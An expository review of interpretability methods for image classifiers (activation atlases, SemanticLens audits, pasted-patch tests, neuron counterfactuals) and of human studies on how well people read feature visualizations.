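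For an audit, the user lists features that the model should and should not rely on for a class. The "ox" audit listed curved horns and a wide muzzle as desirable, and palm trees, carts and Indian people as undesirable. Several neurons that contributed to "ox" matched the undesirable features. The researchers had found some of these associations by inspecting neurons that matched no word on their original list, so the audit still depended on people looking at pictures.

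They then generated images that contained the undesirable features but no ox. When the images had only one such feature, the AUC was above 0.98, meaning that a real photograph of an ox had a higher "ox" logit than a generated image in more than 98% of pairs. When the images combined a person, a palm tree and a cart, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five classes for more than half of them. The surroundings therefore raise the "ox" score, but each has little effect alone.

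An audit of 26 more classes found neurons for undesirable or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This agrees with CRAFT's finding about shovels and people dressed for snow. But the "ox" audit measured a neuron's importance by its highest relevance on any test image, so a neuron that mattered on one photograph can look as important as one that mattered on all of them. The larger audit appears to have used the same measure. If it did, it shows only that the surroundings counted on some photographs in each class.

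The medical audit also tested whether the neurons labelled with a concept are the ones through which that concept affects the decision. In a VGG-16 trained to recognise melanoma, neurons for red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the harmless or "other" class, and neurons for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer because they had such labels. Accuracy on clean images of melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, but the model remained almost as sensitive to the artefacts. Adding red still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with artificial artefacts reduced this sensitivity much.

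The labels pointed to a real weakness but not to all of the neurons behind it. The direction of the error is also odd, because if red skin counts as evidence for "other", adding red should make images without melanoma easier to classify, not harder. Perhaps the remaining neurons respond to redness differently, which the labels and relevance scores did not show.

### Can SemanticLens compare models?

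Unlike two activation atlases, SemanticLens places the neurons of both networks in the space of a third model, so their positions have a common meaning. The similarity of model M to model N is

S(M → N) = average over neurons k in M of the highest cosine similarity between v(k) and any neuron's vector in N

The measure can change when the two models are swapped. Suppose M has neurons for dogs and mops, and N has identical ones plus neurons for cars and boats, whose best matches in M score only 0.4. Then S(M → N) is 1, because every neuron in M has an identical one in N, but S(N → M) is 0.7.

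Dreyer and colleagues compared the ResNet50v2 with an ordinary ResNet50. Both had neurons for birds, but the ResNet50v2, which had more training, had more specialised neurons, such as those for particular textures of dog fur. The ordinary ResNet50 used a mop-like feature for both "mop" and "Komondor", a dog with a coat of white cords, whereas the ResNet50v2 had a feature specific to the dog.

SemanticLens therefore overcomes the atlas's limitation for single neurons, but it does not align two atlases. An atlas shows combinations of channels, which can be clear even when single neurons are not, as Gilboa and Gur-Ari found in their wide networks. SemanticLens could also work with features from sparse autoencoders, though the published experiments concentrate on neurons. Averaging is a problem here too, because a neuron that responds to both cats and cars gets a vector somewhere between the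 two, which may match neither word well.

The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the second model's scores. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) cites research in which CLIP gave similar scores to concepts present in an image and to absent concepts that the image suggested. A neuron for ploughed fields could therefore be labelled "ox", and two models could seem to share a neuron for oxen when one of them only has a neuron for ploughed fields.

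Even a correct match shows only that two neurons respond to similar things, not how their networks use them. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a zebra's stripes and a fish's stripes are similar in meaning, but that a model may need to tell them apart. Finding out whether two models use their matching neurons in the same way would require comparing those neurons' contributions on the same photographs.

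## Testing a reading by changing the image

A reader who sees a channel's picture next to its contribution can nearly always think of an explanation that fits both. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) points out that it is easy to develop an interpretation but harder to show that it leads to a useful understanding of the network. A good fit is weak evidence because the reader came up with the explanation after seeing the results. A better test is to use the explanation to predict how the network will label an altered image before running the network on it.

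Suppose a feature that supports "great white shark" seems to respond to baseballs. Pasting a baseball onto a photograph of another sea animal should then raise the shark's logit. If the logit doesn't rise, something in the reading is wrong. A vaguer reading, such as "the feature responds to sea life and similar shapes", is hard to test because it fits almost any result.

Pasting in a real object also avoids a weakness of synthesised pictures. A synthesised picture that looks like a baseball may excite the network through fine patterns that people overlook. An ordinary photograph of a baseball is unlikely to contain the same patterns, so if pasting one in has the predicted effect, the visible baseball is probably responsible.

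### A baseball on a grey whale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* includes a test of this kind. Its map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" contains a feature that seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. This feature also appears in the mixed5b atlas for "great white shark", although the classes it supports most are kinds of ball, and "baseball" ranks first.

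Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed InceptionV1's top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They call features "multi-use" if they respond to very different things that look alike.

To see why the baseball's size matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that each position it covers at mixed5b subtracts 0.1 from the whale logit, adds 0.5 to the shark logit and adds 1 to the baseball logit.

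| Positions covered (of 49) | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 10 | 4 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 20.5 | 25 |

The small baseball changes the label to the shark because the shark's logit was already only slightly below the whale's. If the shark's logit had started at 2, the label would have gone straight from "grey whale" to "baseball" as the patch grew, even though the feature would have supported the shark just as much. The change in the logit is therefore more informative than whether the label changed.

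Comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" led to a similar test. The scuba diver's side contained something round, shiny and metallic that strongly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues pasted something resembling it into a photograph labelled "snorkel". They concluded that the model seems to use its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks, and they say the baseball later followed much the same pattern.

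The third case was less clear. The map for "frying pan" and "wok" had noodles on the wok's side, but pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for the original class less than the other patches had. Carter and colleagues thought this made sense because the noodles were nearer the middle of the map, where features support both classes about equally. They gave this explanation after seeing the result, but it can be tested. If they are right, then over many patches, those from nearer the edge of the map should have larger effects.

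OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* distinguishes the noodles from the multi-use features. Noodles appear with woks more often, so the model had learned a cue that is correlated with the right answer but isn't part of a wok. A correlation of this kind would not explain the baseball's effect.

### More patches and more photographs

The larger test used sets of ten patches, each including one of the examples above. Carter and colleagues added the patches to 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the original class. The label changed to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, and in about 1 in 2 when they could choose the most effective corner and patch size for each image.

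According to OpenAI, the noodle patch worked 45% of the time, and some other patches worked up to 93% of the time. The noodle patch looked weak on a single photograph, but its success rate over many photographs was close to the overall rate.

A patch could also change the label just by covering the whale. To check for this, the researchers compared each patch with one made of random noise. That is a sensible control for covering the whale, but it doesn't show which part of the baseball matters. Comparing the baseball with a plain white ball would test the proposed reading, that the stitching is responsible. Any patch also works better when its corner and size are chosen for the strongest effect, so a fair comparison needs to choose them that way for the control patch too.

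Carter and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, that not every comparison of two classes reveals such patches, and that not every picture in the map has an effect. Adversarial patches, which a program optimises to fool a network, work far more reliably. The researchers value their patches because people designed them from an understanding of the model, and because the atlas revealed them before anyone knew to look for them.

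The results are good evidence that the feature shared by baseballs and sharks affects InceptionV1's decisions. They do not show that most readings of an atlas are right, because the researchers chose the examples. Estimating how often readings are right would require picking them at random, writing down a prediction for each, and counting both failures and successes.

### Predictions from written labels

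In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) made similar predictions from verbal descriptions of neurons. NetDissect gives each neuron one labelled concept, but Mu and Andreas searched for combinations of up to ten, joined by AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with single concepts, adds one at a time, and keeps the ten formulas that best match the neuron's strongest activations.

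"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using combinations of concepts. The average overlap between label and activations rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. For example, a neuron that NetDissect called "bullring" responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The longer labels fit better but still leave much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

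The weight between a neuron and a class suggested how to change an image. A neuron for water that isn't blue strongly supported "swimming hole", so making the water blue should count against that label. Making it blue changed the network's label to "grotto". Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room".

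The blue water also fooled several networks with other architectures, which suggests a bias in the training data they shared. The igloo did not fool all of them. Fooling another network supports the general claim that blue water counts against "swimming hole", but not the claim about the particular neuron, which the other network doesn't have.

Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, while a street pasted in to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. They hand-picked their examples, report no overall success rate, and warn against treating the labels as causal proof. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) continues the research on such labels, but a label that matches the activations better still needs a test of its effect on the output.

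### Searching for patches automatically

People can also get ideas for patches from synthesised ones. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* used an image generator to make patches that caused a ResNet50 to label bees as flies. The patches seemed to contain colourful balls, so the researchers pasted traffic lights into photographs of bees, and the network's confidence in "fly" rose. They tried ten natural patches for this attack and showed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the confidence rose most. These selected examples show that adding a traffic light to a photograph of a bee can fool the network, but not how often it does.

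Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search. To make the network mistake one class for another, their program, SNAFUE, does the following:

1. Synthesise ten patches that cause the mistake.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the network, and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
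3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch, leaving out images for which the target class is already in the network's top ten.
4. Paste each one at random places into 50 photographs of the original class, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The researchers knew of nine earlier attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, and the program found working patches for all nine. In most cases it found features similar to those people had chosen, along with others they had missed.

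The researchers then ran it on pairs of classes that the network often confuses, and on unrelated pairs of an item of clothing and something found in traffic. In the table, a patch counts as successful if it changes the label to the target class on at least half of the photographs, after subtracting those that already had that label.

| | Similar classes | Clothing and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
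| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful patches | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The noodles, at 45%, would narrowly fail by this standard. As a control, the researchers cut patches from real photographs of the target class and screened them the same way. Only 10.4% of these succeeded on the similar classes. Even a patch from a photograph of the target class usually fails to change the label, so a failed patch is only weak evidence against a reading.

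SNAFUE searches for patches without anyone having to understand the network. A person describes the patches afterwards, for instance by noting that patches of cats make the network mistake envelopes for cartons. The search is therefore better suited to finding faults than to testing a reading of an atlas, though it could show whether a reader has overlooked patches that work better.

### Faults with a known answer

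One direct test of readings is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet50 to make 12 specific mistakes. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in the image made it answer "bullfrog", and a fork often made it answer "cicada". They showed 1,000 people pictures synthesised by nine methods and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. None of the methods led people to the right trigger more than half the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

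Two of the methods closely resembled a semantic dictionary for one class. The researchers doubled the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer on validation photographs, found the ten neurons that raised the target class's logit most, and synthesised a picture of each. In this layer, doubling a neuron's activation raises the logit by exactly that neuron's contribution, so these were the ten neurons with the largest average contributions. Their pictures helped people less than pictures of the class itself did.

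Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually excites a pattern of several neurons, and that many of the ten pictures were distracting. Using ordinary validation photographs probably also made the fault harder to find. A neuron that detects the emoji is unlikely to be very active on a photograph without it, so its contribution would rank low.

### Editing an image to change one neuron

Pasting in an object changes many neurons at once. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, aimed their edits at a single neuron in the last hidden layer. They start with a real photograph and find inputs that make Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reproduce it. They then adjust those inputs to maximise, roughly,

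activation of the neuron − w × (squared change to the pixels of the main object)

where w sets how strongly the program protects the object. To lower the neuron, the program minimises its activation instead. Because the generator draws the result, the edited image still looks like a photograph. The researchers call it a neuron counterfactual.

They applied this to neurons that earlier work had labelled as spurious. Raising the activation of a neuron linked to "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing the activation of a neuron linked to "prairie chicken" did the same with dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but the network's confidence in each class changed a lot. An older method that edits pixels directly raised the neurons' activations further, but its images looked artificial and mostly lowered the confidence in the class, so a stronger response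 from the neuron doesn't guarantee a better test.

As a numerical check, Augustin and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's heatmap lay outside the main object in the edited images. The share was 77% to 86% for four neurons labelled as spurious and 31% to 50% for four labelled as part of the object. The gap fits the labels, but the sample is only eight neurons. Protecting the object also pushes the edits into the background for every neuron.

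The same generator can test whether neurons that seem similar actually differ, which the pictures of floppy-ear detectors left unresolved. Augustin and colleagues took four neurons in another network that all responded to water and, for each one, synthesised images that strongly excited it. Images made for one neuron did not strongly activate the other three, so labelling all four "water" would have hidden a real difference between them.

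The researchers also changed combinations of neurons, which they found by applying principal component analysis to the neurons' contributions to a class. Increasing one combination for "great white shark" altered the surface of the water in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The network then classified both images as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

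These edits depend on what Stable Diffusion can draw, so the method may miss a fault involving a concept that Stable Diffusion has never learned. The program can also outline the object wrongly and protect the wrong part of the photograph.

### Silencing the neuron instead

Setting a neuron to zero inside the network leaves the photograph alone, so it tests a different claim.

| Test | What changes | Claim it tests |
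|---|---|---|
| Paste in an object | All neurons that respond to the object or to what it covers | Adding this object changes the decision |
| Edit the image to raise or lower one neuron | That neuron and any others that respond to the edit | Whatever excites this neuron affects the class |
| Silence the neuron | That neuron and those that depend on it | This neuron affected the score on this photograph |

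Suppose sand excites two neurons in the last hidden layer, and each adds 1.5 to the "fiddler crab" logit. Removing the sand from the photograph lowers the logit by 3, but silencing one neuron lowers it by only 1.5. Someone who only edited the photograph might credit one neuron with the whole effect. Silencing the neuron measures its contribution but doesn't show that it responds to sand.

In this layer, researchers don't need a separate experiment to measure the effect of silencing a neuron, because the drop in the logit equals the neuron's contribution. In earlier layers, the gradient's estimate can differ from the effect of actually removing the neuron, so they have to run the network again without it.

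To check the whole reading, a researcher could combine the two tests by removing the sand while holding one neuron at its original activation. In the example, the logit would then fall by 1.5 instead of 3, so half of the sand's effect passes through that neuron.

Dreyer and colleagues audited a melanoma classifier and removed the neurons whose labels named artefacts. Adding red to the images still affected the classifier's decision.

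## What human readers get from the pictures

In the baseball test, people first looked at an atlas, recognised a baseball and guessed how it would affect the label. Several experiments have measured how well people read such pictures, using tasks that each call for a different kind of understanding.

| Task | What a reader would do with the floppy ear channel |
|---|---|
| Name the picture | Describe it as a drooping, furry flap |
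| Predict the unit | Tell which of two new photographs excites the channel more |
| Explain the decision | Tell whether the ear is the reason the network answered "Labrador retriever" |

A reader who describes a channel's picture accurately will still predict poorly which images activate the channel if it also responds to something the picture doesn't show, such as car doors. Even a reader who predicts this perfectly may not know whether the network used the channel on a given photograph. Most experiments have tested prediction, where a computer can check the answers.

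### The two-choice task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies use. Readers saw images that excited a channel in InceptionV1 strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new photographs excited it more. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Readers also rated their confidence.

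The images that strongly excited a channel were either synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. The researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline. Ten people took part in the main experiment, which covered channels from many layers.

| Images shown as a guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% |
| Synthetic pictures | 82 ± 4% |
| Photographs | 92 ± 2% |

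The synthetic pictures clearly helped, but the photographs helped more. With photographs, people who answered correctly were also much more often very confident, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

The gap between 82% and 92% correct is larger than it looks, because lucky guesses raise both scores. Suppose a reader knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, getting half of those right. The reader's score is then k + (1 − k)/2, so 82% correct means knowing the answer 64% of the time, and 92% means knowing it 84% of the time. On this simple model, photographs cut the share of trials in which people had to guess from 36% to 16%.

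A further experiment with 23 people compared lay readers with people who knew convolutional networks. The two groups did about equally well, though Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better, and both groups did better with photographs. Participants scored only slightly higher on channels selected for their clear pictures, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. The published examples therefore don't seem to make InceptionV1's channels look much more readable than they are.

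Trials with a single guiding image are the most relevant to semantic dictionaries, because a standard dictionary stores one synthetic picture per channel. People were right 65 ± 5% of the time with one synthetic picture and 73 ± 4% with one photograph. By the calculation above, they knew the answer in only 30% and 46% of trials. A standard dictionary gives its readers only one synthetic picture, so their accuracy is closer to the 65% than to the 82%.

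The task favours photographs somewhat, because the two images to choose between are also photographs. If a channel detects floppy ears, a photograph of a beagle helps a reader pick another photograph of a beagle, even if the reader never notices the ears. Borowski and colleagues used photographs because people usually want to understand what a network does with real images, which is also the purpose of a semantic dictionary. The result may also be partly due to the networks themselves, since Geirhos and colleagues found that InceptionV1 processes synthetic pictures differently from photographs in most of its layers.

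### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic pictures could reply that the two-choice task doesn't test the pictures' main advantage. Synthetic pictures leave out the incidental surroundings that photographs contain, so they should be better at showing which part of a photograph matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this idea on InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image. A program tried every position for the square and kept two versions, the one that excited the channel least and the one that excited it most. Readers saw both versions and had to say which excited the channel more. For a floppy ear channel, for example, covering the ear should reduce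 the channel's activation far more than covering the lawn.

The study recruited 323 crowd workers, and its two first authors also did the task as experts. Each crowd worker saw only one kind of guiding image.

| Images shown as a guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine synthetic pictures | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, in three different forms | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 3% |

These figures are from the paper's abstract, and its results section gives 67% for synthetic pictures. The three forms were ordinary photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic pictures, and photographs blurred except at the most important patch.

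People did better than chance even without a guide. They may have assumed that the channel responds to the main object and that a patch of empty sky matters little. Synthetic pictures raised their scores by only eight percentage points and had no significant advantage over any of the alternatives. The experts' scores also varied little with the kind of image.

This is good evidence against the claim that synthetic pictures give people a better understanding of causes, but it doesn't show that the pictures contain the wrong things. The blurred photographs showed which patch mattered and helped no more than the others, so the task itself is probably part of the difficulty. Some channels respond to things that are hard to locate, and sometimes the two covered versions activate a channel almost equally.

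### Larger models and harder choices

Researchers had some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to read, because having more neurons reduces the need for each one to represent several features. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by comparing nine models using the two-choice task. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about a million to 400 million images.

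Neither kind of growth improved readers' scores. With synthetic pictures, their scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. Photographs still helped readers more than synthetic pictures did in every network, including the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Even the scores of about 80% with photographs are a best case, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. Performance dropped sharply with photographs that had less extreme activations. That fits Geirhos and colleagues' argument that images from the extremes don't show how a unit behaves in between. A semantic dictionary has the same problem, because many of a photograph's activations are moderate.

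Colin and colleagues' control experiment suggests that people can also get some answers right in the two-choice task by using the weakly exciting images alone to rule out a photograph. Borowski and colleagues' trials with a single guiding image showed no weakly exciting images, so this shortcut cannot explain the 65% and the 73%.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Directions learned from many photographs are supposed to separate the meanings that polysemantic neurons mix. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested whether people notice the difference. It used 80 neurons from 43 layers of a ResNet-50 and paired each with a learned direction. To find that direction, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most, factored the activations with CRAFT, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

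Each participant did the two-choice task with either neurons or learned features. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 393 who passed the checks:

- In the basic version, photographs were the guide, as in the earlier studies.
- In a stricter version, the weakly exciting photographs came from the same categories as the strongly exciting ones, or from related categories where necessary, which makes it harder to answer by elimination.
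- Another version combined photographs with synthetic pictures.

People did significantly better with the learned features in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. In the stricter version, scores for neurons in the last block of layers fell steeply. This suggests that people had been identifying some of those neurons by category alone, although the overall difference between the stricter and basic versions was not significant.

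The results support using learned features as dictionary entries, but the choice of which directions to test probably favored them. Suppose a neuron responds to cats in 200 of its 300 photographs and to cars in the other 100. The researchers would most likely have kept the cat direction and compared it with the whole neuron. A complete dictionary would also need an entry for cars, and the experiment did not test how readable the less common directions are.

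The study also set each neuron or learned feature to zero and measured how far the logit fell. Removing learned features lowered it more overall. This is encouraging, but a learned feature usually spans many channels, so removing one can change more of the layer than removing a single neuron does.

*Local vs distributed representations* calls the score on the two-choice task a measure of visual coherence, meaning how well a set of images seems to belong together. A reader might choose the right photograph because it is the same shade of green as the others, without being able to say what the feature is or why the network responds to it.

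### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and picked one photograph from each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction, measuring contribution as activation times gradient. Readers therefore saw the kind of features that would come first in a semantic dictionary sorted by contribution.

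For each feature, readers saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. Some readers then had to click where the feature would respond in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

The score for a click depends on how the clicked pixel ranks among all the pixels of a hidden heatmap for the new photograph. A click on a pixel with the heatmap's average value scores 50, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 100. If the average value lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75, because it is halfway between the average and the top. This adjustment makes scores comparable between heatmaps with a small bright spot and heatmaps with a broad glow.

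The table gives the results for each model. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model.

| Model | Score for clicks | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
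| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. They felt surest about DINOv2's features, but their clicks were the least accurate for that model and their descriptions agreed the least. Someone reading a semantic dictionary usually has only that confidence to go by, so even a picture that seems obvious should be checked against new photographs.

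Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to read. Across the six models, the average compactness of the heatmaps correlated strongly with the click scores (0.91). Six models is a small sample, and people may also score better on compact features because their heatmaps have one clear target.

The size of the gaps between models depends on how the program makes the hidden heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B fell to 73.8 and DINOv3 to 72.4. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best general-purpose model shrank from about 6 points to 1.4. This weakens the evidence that ordinary classifiers are easier to read.

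### An atlas for pathologists

All these experiments concern single units. For activation atlases, the most detailed evidence comes from *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, a 2026 study in which four pathologists labelled the cells of several atlases. Pathologists are demanding readers because they already know what the tissue should look like.

The network was UNI, a vision transformer trained on pathology images, with a new final layer for each classification task. One task was to sort small patches of colorectal tissue into nine classes, including fat, muscle, mucus and tumour. The other tasks were to identify types of cancer, up to eleven in one task.

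The researchers built each atlas much as Carter and colleagues did, using t-SNE for the layout and activation times gradient for the contributions. The grid had 10 × 10 cells for tissue and 20 × 20 for cancers. They took one activation vector from each training patch, using the class token, an extra vector in which a transformer gathers information about the whole image. This vector describes the whole patch, so they did not have to pick a position at random. They drew each cell's picture by minimising the squared distance between the picture's activations and the cell's average vector over 8,192 steps, instead of the angle-weighted objective.

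The researchers inspected atlases from all 24 layers for the tissue task and chose layer 14. Earlier layers separated the tissues poorly, and later ones gave more detailed but fragmented maps. The choice is reasonable, but it means the results describe a layer selected partly for its clear organisation.

They also made class pictures, each of which maximises the logit of one class. The pathologists gave every real scan, class picture and atlas cell a single label, or marked it as uncertain.

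### How κ measures agreement

The study reports agreement mainly as Fleiss' κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over all images. Pₑ is the share that would agree if raters assigned labels at random while keeping each label's overall frequency. Complete agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

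Four raters form six pairs. If three raters call an image "muscle" and one calls it "stroma" (connective tissue), three of the six pairs agree, so the image scores 0.5. P is the average of these scores over all images. If P is 0.70 and there are two equally common labels, Pₑ is 0.50 and κ is 0.40. With nine equally common labels and the same P, Pₑ is 0.11 and κ is 0.66, because raters are much less likely to agree by chance.

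The table gives the results for the nine tissue classes. The last column converts each κ into the share of pairs that would agree if the pathologists used all nine labels equally often.

| Images | κ | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 0.75 | 78% |
| Class pictures | 0.31 | 39% |
| Atlas cells | 0.58 | 63% |

Readers agreed much more about the atlas cells than about the class pictures, probably because an atlas picture is made to match an average of real activations, while a class picture is made to maximize one logit. However, the two kinds of picture also came from different layers and showed different mixes of tissues, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

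For cancers, κ ranged from 0.82 for broad groups to 0.11 for individual types. These two figures come from different sets of cancers, so the drop reflects both the finer grouping and the difference in cancers. In the table, the broad grouping treats all adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming tissue) as one class.

| Atlas | Adenocarcinomas grouped | Every cancer separate |
|---|---|---|
| Five types of cancer | 0.82 | 0.59 |
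| Eleven types of cancer | 0.37 | 0.11 |

In the set of five, grouping adenocarcinomas merges only colon and rectal cancer, which look much alike under a microscope. Separating them lowered κ from 0.82 to 0.59. A set of eight cancer types reached only 0.30 even with adenocarcinomas grouped. That set consists entirely of carcinomas, which are harder to tell apart than the lymphoma, melanoma, sarcoma and adenocarcinoma in the set of five. The number of labels doesn't explain the difference, because grouping leaves four in both sets.

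### Why agreement is not correctness

κ compares the pathologists with one another and makes no reference to the right answer. Suppose a cell averages 60 patches of stroma and 40 of muscle, and all four pathologists call the picture "muscle". All six pairs agree, although most of the patches were stroma. This is a realistic mistake, because both tissues contain long, thin cells and stain pink, and the pathologists did confuse them in the class pictures.

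A class picture has an intended answer, and the pathologists' accuracy on the tissue pictures was moderate to high despite their low agreement. An atlas cell may not have a single correct answer, because a cell that mixes two tissues could reasonably be given either name. The study used the most common class among a cell's patches as a reference, but because of this ambiguity it treats agreement as a measure of how consistently people interpret the pictures, not as a validation of the model.

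A classifier can be accurate even when pathologists disagree about its atlas. The classifier for eleven types of cancer was correct about 86% of the time, yet the pathologists hardly agreed on the atlas made from its layer 14. The information that separates the types may emerge only in later layers, or layer 14 may contain it in a form that the pictures don't show.

The study attributes the ambiguity in the atlases to real similarity between the cancers, which pathologists also find harder to agree on in scans. That explains why κ falls from one task to another, but not why the pathologists agreed less on atlas cells than on scans of the same nine tissues. Some of that ambiguity must come from the averaging, the synthesis or the network itself.

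The researchers also compared the pathologists' labels with labels based on each class's contribution to a cell. On the tissue atlas and for the broad groups of cancers, these labels matched a pathologist's about as often as another pathologist's did. The match was weaker for individual cancer types. These results support the way an atlas pairs pictures with class labels, since people who saw only the picture often named the class that the contributions favoured. But agreement on the class doesn't show that the pathologists recognised the particular features that raised its logit.

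### From a picture to a decision

Experiments have tested naming and prediction directly, but the explanation of decisions only in part. The closest test of neuron pictures is the search for planted faults by Casper and colleagues, in which most people missed the right trigger whichever method they used.

The planted faults were not especially subtle. Four of the twelve triggers were small patches, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur, and four were ordinary objects. The patches and styles produced the planted mistake in 82% to 100% of images, and the objects did so in 31% to 43%. The researchers also gave each method an advantage by generating 100 pictures with it and using only the ten that scored best on the method's own objective.

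The researchers in this experiment used contributions to choose which inner neurons to draw, and Colin and colleagues chose their features the same way. Neither task, however, required participants to use the contributions. The CRAFT study came closer to testing explanations, because its participants had to predict a classifier's answers, but it tested learned concepts rather than the pictures and scores of a semantic dictionary. The crowd workers who marked spurious neurons for Singla and Feizi judged whether a feature belonged to the object, which is closer to naming.

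These experiments tested the pictures thoroughly, but none measured whether showing people a neuron's picture together with its contribution helped them explain a decision, which is the central claim for semantic dictionaries.

Such a test would need a question that neither the pictures nor the scores can answer alone. In the invented example of the puppy and the kitten, the floppy ear channel puts "Labrador" ahead of "tiger cat", and the snout channel makes no difference. Researchers could ask people which part of the photograph to cover so that "tiger cat" wins. People who see only the pictures might choose the snout, because it looks the most like a dog, while those who see only the scores would know that one channel matters most but not what to cover. People who see both could choose the ear, and researchers could check that choice by running the network on the covered photograph.
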